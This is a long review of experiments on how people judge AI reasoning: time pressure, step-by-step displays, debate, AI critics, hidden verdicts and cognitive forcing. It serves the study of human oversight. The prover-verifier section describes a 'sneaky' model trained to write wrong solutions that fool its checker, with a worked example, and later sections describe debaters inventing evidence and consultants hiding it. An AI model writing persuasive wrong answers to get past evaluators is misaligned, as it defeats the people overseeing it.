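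In the code-repair experiment, splitting up the faulty programs raised the repair rate by 33 points for both experts and non-experts. Measured by failures, though, experts benefited more, because their failures fell by about three quarters and non-experts' by only about half. These results don't show that a clearer breakdown also helps experts recognize when nothing is wrong.

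## How the time available changes the result

Experts can check a step faster than novices, but even an expert can only check the steps they have time to read. If an answer has n steps and each takes t seconds to check, an evaluator with T seconds can check at most a fraction T/(nt) of the steps, or all of them if T/(nt) is above 1. At 10 seconds per step, someone with 60 seconds can check all of a six-step solution but only a fifth of a 30-step one.

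### Six steps or thirty in one minute

Longer reasoning can still be better for someone with enough time. Suppose an AI can write the same solution as six large steps or 30 small ones. As in the earlier examples, people catch 70% of bad large steps (d) and wrongly flag 5% of good ones (f). Small steps are easier to judge, so people catch 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 1% of the good ones. A wrong answer has one bad step, which could be anywhere. If people have found nothing wrong when the time runs out, they accept the answer. Someone who reads k of the n steps then has these acceptance rates:

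H = (1 − f)ᵏ

F = (k/n)(1 − d)(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − k/n)(1 − f)ᵏ

The first part of F covers wrong answers where people read the bad step but didn't notice the error, and the second covers those where they never reached that step.

| Reasoning | Time | Share read | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 large steps | 1 minute | 100% | 74% | 23% | 1.36 |
| 30 small steps | 5 minutes | 100% | 74% | 4% | 2.42 |
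| 30 small steps | 1 minute | 20% | 94% | 76% | 0.85 |
| 30 small steps, 6 marked as risky | 1 minute | 20% | 94% | 23% | 2.32 |

With five minutes, people do much better with the small steps. With one minute they do worse, because four times out of five the bad step is in the part they don't read. They also accept more right answers, because reading fewer steps gives them fewer chances to mistake a good step for a bad one. In an experiment they would look more trusting, even though they judge each step just as well as before.

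In the last row, the display marks the six steps most likely to be wrong, and the bad step is among them 80% of the time. F drops from 76% to 23%. If the marks were no better than random, F would stay at 76%. An 80% hit rate is realistic, since the automated system that marked errors in long reasoning traces achieved it. But most of that system's marks were false alarms, so a long trace might contain more marks than anyone could check in a minute. People might also assume that unmarked steps are correct and skip them even when they have time to check.

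The total checking time matters more than the number of steps. If each small step took two seconds to check, all 30 would fit into a minute.

### Working against a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested how a timer changes the way people use an AI's advice. People played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", which people could check against the rules.

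In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw a countdown for the whole session and another that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. People could exceed the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others answered first and could then revise their answer. The last two columns show how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. (Second-best answers earned half credit for accuracy.)

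| Help | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

People who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast with the timer and lost only 3 points of accuracy. But those two measures don't show that they also followed more of the AI's bad recommendations, 59% instead of 41%, which is about seven more for every 100 aliens.

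Following the AI more often was a reasonable response to the timer, because people working alone under time pressure scored 51%, while the AI's recommendations would have scored 70%. The cost-benefit account of checking also predicts this response, because a timer makes each second of checking harder to spare.

Overreliance rose less when people had to answer first, but the two increases differ by 10 points with a standard error of about 9, so the difference could be due to chance. Among people with a timer, those who answered first followed significantly fewer bad recommendations, which is stronger evidence that answering first reduces overreliance.

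Everyone who saw a recommendation also saw the reason for it, so the experiment can't show whether reasons help more or less when time is short. Participants could use the reasons to confirm that a medicine was valid, but not that it was the best one. To find a better medicine, they had to work through more of the rules, which people in a hurry are likely to skip.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant. After working under a timer, people kept working quickly when it was gone. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone who learns to skim an AI's reasoning during a busy week may keep skimming when they have more time.

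### Moving away from the first answer

A time limit could also leave people stuck on the first answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from an initial value and adjust, but adjusting takes effort and they often stop too soon.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time reduces anchoring on an AI's prediction. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. The participants then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 students, with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction for eight of the students.

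People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions regardless of the time, so the extra seconds didn't just make them more suspicious in general. The fitted increase over those 15 seconds was about 15 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 27.

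The participants were much worse at noticing the AI's own mistakes than at noticing the reversed predictions. The reported accuracy implies that seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were wrong. Even if participants had rejected unaltered predictions only when those were wrong, they would have accepted about 60% of these errors. The reversed predictions came from cases that the AI had originally judged correctly, so the right answer was probably easier to see.

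In a second experiment with 479 people, the researchers tried to give people more time where it would help most. One group got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Another group got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The AI lacked three of the facts that people could see, so they had a chance to correct it. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was unsure and wrong.

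| Group | Seconds for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% |
| More time, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. People did better when they had extra time and also knew that the AI was unsure, but no group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label may explain the whole improvement. Even the best group with AI help was 18 percentage points less accurate in these cases than people who never saw the AI's prediction. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

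More time can also make people agree with an AI more. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered spatial reasoning and counting questions before they saw an AI's suggestion. The researchers separately varied how long people had to give their first answer and how long they had to weigh the suggestion. People with more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

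This seems to contradict the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, but anchoring could explain both results. In the student experiment, the AI's prediction came first, and more time helped people move away from it. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people's own answers came first, and they generally stuck to them unless they had time to reconsider. If so, a short limit would favor whichever answer came first. The alien experiment fits less well, because people who answered first followed slightly more bad advice with a timer. But that increase could be due to chance, and the timer shortened both stages.

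Having time to reconsider may not help if the person and the AI are wrong in the same way. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines this problem in pathology, where an AI's error can confirm a pathologist's mistaken opinion, and warns that time pressure may make the problem worse.

None of these three experiments used prose reasoning from a language model. The alien puzzles came closest, with a reason a few words long. The time needed to read the reasoning therefore mattered much less than it would with a long trace.

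### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers could instead try to make the reasoning quicker to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model at OpenAI to write reasoning like this. They used grade-school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which is now old.

Models may need training to keep their solutions readable. In one experiment, a model rewarded only for correct answers got more problems right, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct.

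Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round had two stages:

- The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The prover learned to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

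The researchers then added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write. In the terms used for people, the verifier's H would be 100% and its F zero, even against a model trying to fool it.

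The design of the reward mattered a lot. In one version, the reward put being correct ahead of being convincing for the helpful role, and being incorrect ahead of being convincing for the sneaky role. The two roles then began to write in different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the math. The version that worked best penalized any solution the verifier found less convincing than average, whether or not it was correct.

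To see whether this helped people too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. With solutions from the helpful prover, people's accuracy returned to about its original level.

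The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as the model's did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

These results show that training can make solutions easier or harder for people to judge in 45 seconds. But everyone had the same limit, so we don't know how many of the extra errors came from the solutions' length and how many from their garbled text. More time would probably help much more with a long but clear solution than with an unintelligible one. The error figures also combine wrong solutions people accepted with right ones they rejected.

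The sneaky prover shows a risk of the same method. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The multiplication is correct but uses the wrong number, like the 10% tax on $80, and someone in a hurry could easily approve it. In a pilot study, people became worse at catching sneaky solutions from later rounds. The study had only ten people, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

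The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one set of easy problems. It failed when the verifier was made much smaller and when the verifier was as large as the prover.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only to be correct, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to write clearly. They then leave the solver unchanged and train a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that less capable systems can check.

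For human evaluators, the translator would need to keep the solver's mistakes visible. If it tidied up a confused, wrong solution, it could remove the signs that might have made people reject it.

### A time limit is different from time spent

Many studies record how long people took, but that doesn't show what would happen if they had more or less time. People choose how long to spend, and they may spend longer because a problem is hard, because the text is long, or because they are careful. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more also answered faster. This could mean that rushing causes overreliance, or that people who have decided to follow the AI have less to do. (The statistics also need correcting. A correlation of −0.04 among 138 people can't have the reported p-value of 0.0008.)

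In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students took about a minute to check each math solution, whichever display they used, so we can't tell from it which display would work best with a 20-second limit. In the law-school study by Fernandes and colleagues, sessions in the three groups averaged 43, 51 and 59 minutes. The researchers didn't vary how much time people had, so we can't infer from these differences whether a deadline would have made long traces more harmful.

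A time limit doesn't determine how long people spend thinking, either. In the first student experiment, people had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, but only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it.

Wen and colleagues did limit the time for their reading task, and most people had time to read only about a fifth of the passage, the same share as in the 30-step example. But everyone had the same limit, so the study can't show how many of the model's misleading arguments would still have convinced people who had read the whole passage.

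A University of Chicago experiment on critical thinking gave people either 10 or 30 minutes for a task and let them use a language model early, late or throughout. It tested when people should have access to a model, but not whether they should see its reasoning.

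## Presentations designed to make people check

Even with plenty of time, people can read an AI's reasoning without testing it. Some researchers have therefore tried displays that make evaluators choose between two arguments, check a specific criticism, reach a verdict from the evidence, or work out an answer before accepting the AI's. Any of these displays could lower wrong-answer acceptance (F) just by making people reject more answers, right or wrong, so right-answer acceptance (H) matters too.

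### Choosing between two arguments

In a debate about the $80 jacket, one AI would defend $32 as the answer and another would defend $34. The first might argue that the 10% sales tax is $8. The second could reply that the shop taxes the reduced price of $60, so the tax is $6. Someone who would have skimmed past the $8 now has to decide which price the shop taxes, and can find out by rereading the question.

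Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs through debates like this, with a person judging which side gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. (The two-sided explanations in the exam experiment were a simpler version, with both cases in one text and no replies.)

Most of the early experiments with human judges used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question about a story had a right answer and a tempting wrong one.

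The first study, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with each story. One group saw only the story. A second also saw short quotations that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third saw the story, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. People did best with the quotations but no arguments. Changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds in a pilot study made almost no difference.

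The arguments might have failed because neither side replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, added rebuttals and raised the time limit to five minutes. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group, and they could decline to answer. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time when they saw only quotations, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals. When the researchers penalized mistakes more heavily, judges chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without the arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

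The first success came in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where judges could no longer read the story themselves. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, most from New York University's debate team. In comparison sessions, a single "consultant" argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, while the judge asked questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

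The table shows how this affects H and F. For debates, it uses the judge's rates of right and wrong choices in place of H and F, because the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would have given by itself. The human consultant's H is based on the assumption that exactly half the consultants were honest.

| Who argued | H | F | d' | Accuracy at p = 50% | Accuracy at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
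| One person | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | 74% | 85% |
| Two people | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4 alone | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 80% | 75% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 22% | 1.54 | 78% | 78% |

With human experts, debate cut the share of wrong answers judges accepted (F) by 24 percentage points and the share of right answers they accepted (H) by about 4, so judges weren't just rejecting more answers overall. But if the expert were right 90% of the time and these rates held, debate would be no more accurate than a consultant. Among 1,000 answers, judges would accept 24 fewer wrong ones and reject 36 more right ones. A debate presents both answers as equally plausible, so judges don't learn which one a good AI prefers, which is useful information.

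Debate didn't help judges when GPT-4 did the arguing, mostly because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

A few months later, better AI debaters did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and had another model pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The 21 human judges, who had practiced for several weeks, were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a consultant. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

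### Why the later debates helped

The time limit probably wasn't the main reason for the early failures. In the second time-limited experiment, most judges didn't need the full five minutes, and the rebuttals still didn't help.

The comparison groups matter more. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments to quotations alone, while the later studies compared two debating experts to a single expert, or consultant, who might be lying. A lying consultant can leave out the passage that reveals the correct answer, but a debate opponent has a reason to quote it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

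So the results can fit together. Opposing arguments help when they show people evidence they wouldn't otherwise see, and add little when people already have it. Neither of the later studies tested human judges with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges, which were more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The AI judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story.

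The judges also differed, since the first experiment used crowdworkers and many of the judges in the 2023 study were competitive debaters. Even these judges made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

Training for persuasion also has a different effect in debate. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate, much as we would expect from the earlier argument about training for approval. When they made debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer. This is encouraging, but the judges were AIs, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations.

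### Debates about the real world

Later experiments used questions about real facts, on which people may already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. People judged claims more accurately after a debate than after a session with a consultant. Among people with mainstream views who remained wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% with the consultant and 9.9% with debate.

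Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known technologies. For example, one debater argued that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other argued that it had only supported exploratory research. People chose an answer, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who talked to a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

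This somewhat overstates the advantage of debate. The debate group started below 50%, so even people who switched answers at random would have improved. After the session, the debate group was 9 points more accurate than the consultant group, with a standard error of about 8. But three other groups also read debates and were right between 54% and 63% of the time afterward, so the debates probably helped a little.

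These gains are much smaller than those with science fiction stories. One likely reason is that the debaters had no verified quotations to offer, so judges had to decide which of two unsupported accounts sounded right. Combining people's votes after the debate, with more weight given to confident people, gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing.

### Checking a specific criticism

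A critic gives the evaluator one thing to look at. In the jacket example, an AI critic might write, "The tax should be 10% of the reduced price, $60, not of $80." Anyone can check that in a few seconds. But a critic might also write, "This solution forgets to take off the discount." That is false, since the solution subtracts $20. An evaluator who trusts the critic would reject the answer for the wrong reason, and would have rejected it even if it had been right.

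An early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found that people noticed more flaws in a model's answers when they saw criticisms the model had written, and took only slightly longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but people also found more of the serious ones. Among the kinds of flaws, the increase was largest for omissions, which is promising because people often overlook them.

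People also rated answers lower when they had this help. A count of flaws can't show whether this is because they judged bad answers more accurately or because a list of small complaints makes any answer look worse.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a human's 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

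How much filtering a critic's objections matters depends on how often the original AI is right. Suppose a critic finds a real flaw in 70% of wrong answers and reports a nonexistent one in 20% of right answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, it will criticize 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones. Someone who believes every criticism will accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If they instead dismiss three quarters of the false criticisms and a tenth of the valid ones, they will accept 95% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones, or 135 more right answers and only seven more wrong ones.

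Both studies used models that are now old. Current AI critics find many more errors but still miss some. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. The test didn't measure how often the systems flagged sound work.

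*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews of real papers at a large AI conference, where written feedback was also mixed. Some people praised the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while others complained that the reviews contained factual errors and misread the papers.

Someone therefore has to check the critic, and people aren't especially good at it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the assessments and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They also often disagreed with an assessment without changing their own rating of the video.

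A critic also needs to be better than the person it is helping. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges that saw a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this also holds for human judges, criticism will help novices more than experts unless the critic is very good.

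### Seeing the evidence but not the verdict

Another approach is to show people what the AI found but hide its conclusion. For the jacket, the display might highlight the words "adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price", and the evaluator would work out the change. Evaluators can't simply agree with the AI's answer of $32 because they don't see it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this with other kinds of help in the fact-checking experiment from *Human-AI Complementarity*. People decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, quoted the most useful pages, explained whether each claim was true, and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

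They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better.

When the assistant was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations reached the right verdict 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the assistant was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. If we count reaching the assistant's verdict as accepting it, H rose by 8 points and F fell by 2.5, though the fall in F could easily be due to chance. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

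Seeing everything except the confidence score raised H further, to 86%. But when the assistant was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. If their overall accuracy stayed at the 69% that people achieved without help, they must have accepted about 56% of the wrong verdicts. Seeing just the verdict and a confidence score also made people follow more wrong verdicts, but seeing the verdict alone had no clear effect of this kind. This suggests that the supporting material made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

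The researchers also showed some people two full explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This one-round debate neither helped people when the assistant was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They may have ignored it. People were less accurate with the debate than with the quotations, which fits the finding from the science fiction stories that evidence helps more than arguments about it.

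A system can hide the AI's verdicts from people and still use them if it shows people only the hard cases. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and used a majority vote of people for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving those people the quotations raised it to 91.3%. The clickable sources in the trivia experiment had a similar advantage, although people there could also see the AI's answer.

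The benefit didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of people had become much better at fact-checking, and their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence score now made them significantly less accurate. They may have learned to find the evidence themselves. A display that helps a new evaluator could therefore be useless or even harmful a few months later.

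### Working before accepting

Designers can also make evaluators write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait before the AI's reasoning appears. For example, an evaluator might have to write down how much change the customer gets before seeing the AI's answer of "$32". Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that cognitive forcing led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations than explanations alone did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in that experiment also followed fewer right ones. In the experiment with sick aliens, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation also seemed to protect people with a timer from following wrong advice.

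In *To Trust or to Think*, cognitive forcing gave the most help to people who enjoy hard thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), who probably need the least prompting to think carefully. Participants also tended to trust and prefer the designs that led to worse decisions, so a company that chose displays by user ratings might drop the ones that led to better decisions.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects instead that even when a display withholds the recommendation at first, its explanation still covers only the AI's choice. An evaluator who thinks hard about the reasons for $32 may never consider $34.

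*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful. Its 400 participants answered law school admissions questions, saw GPT-4o's advice, and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. Some people saw a reminder to verify it, and some saw red or pink highlighting on the words GPT-4o was least certain about. For others, the advice gave reasons for an answer without naming it, so they had to work out which answer the reasons supported. H and F here cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

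| Display | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers (F). Highlighting reduced their acceptance of correct answers (H) by almost as much, so it seems mainly to have made them more suspicious. Leaving the answer unnamed lowered F by 19 points and H by 8, which would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm. But the improvement in d', which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, is no larger than its standard error of roughly 0.3.

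Surprisingly, the reminder, a single sentence at the end of the advice, did best. Bo and colleagues found that it significantly improved the ratio of H to F (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result in 12 tests of that ratio across two tasks, so it could be due to chance. A reminder on every answer would also probably lose its effect as people got used to it.

The second task was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. One group saw GPT-4o's reasoning with the final calculation missing. If we count any move toward the advice as accepting it, H fell from 91% to 67% and F from 85% to 57%, while discrimination stayed at about 0.3. The ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first estimate nearly doubled. Some people apparently decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

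The jacket problem suggests another reason why leaving out the last step may not help. Suppose the display ends at "The customer pays $68" and the evaluator has to subtract this from $100. They will correctly get $32 without having to look at the tax, and having done some of the work may make them surer of the result. Leaving the tax blank would be much better, because they would have to decide which price to use.

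People in this experiment were already poor judges of their own decisions. On the law school questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they made the right choice. Among people who followed the advice, only those shown the reminder gained significantly less confidence when it was wrong.

### Adding these to a subquestion tree

Debate is the method that fits most naturally with a tree. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to factored cognition, because a debate can narrow to one claim that is easy to verify. In the jacket tree, the two sides would agree about the discounted price and disagree about the tax, so the judge would only need to read the tax branch.

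In the human experiments with science fiction stories, judges read the whole exchange. Khan and colleagues contrast this with the original proposal, where the judge settles only one part of the argument. Ought's claim trees were closer to that proposal, since each step came with quotations against it. But no group saw the same trees without those quotations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

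A critic's comments could be attached to individual branches in the same way. The nested display that marked likely errors in long reasoning traces already did something similar, but it was not compared with unmarked reasoning. Attaching comments to branches would also not fix the critic's weakness with omissions, because a missing question has no branch to mark.

The best evidence on combining a breakdown with a hidden verdict is the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the one case where researchers tested this combination. The assistant's reasoning was a list of claims with an explanation of each, like a tree with one level. People who saw this list and the quotations without any verdicts did better than people without help on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. They did slightly worse on the others, though that could be chance, and their overall accuracy didn't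 clearly improve. The experiment therefore gives no sign that adding a breakdown to the evidence helped.

None of these experiments asked evaluators to answer a subquestion before seeing the AI's subanswer. Subtask delegation is similar, but people could usually see the AI's answer. In the jacket example, having evaluators work out the tax before seeing the AI's figure of $8 would probably expose the error, but doing the same for the $20 discount would not. A designer wouldn't know in advance which subanswer was wrong, and making people work out every one would take as long as solving the problem without the AI.
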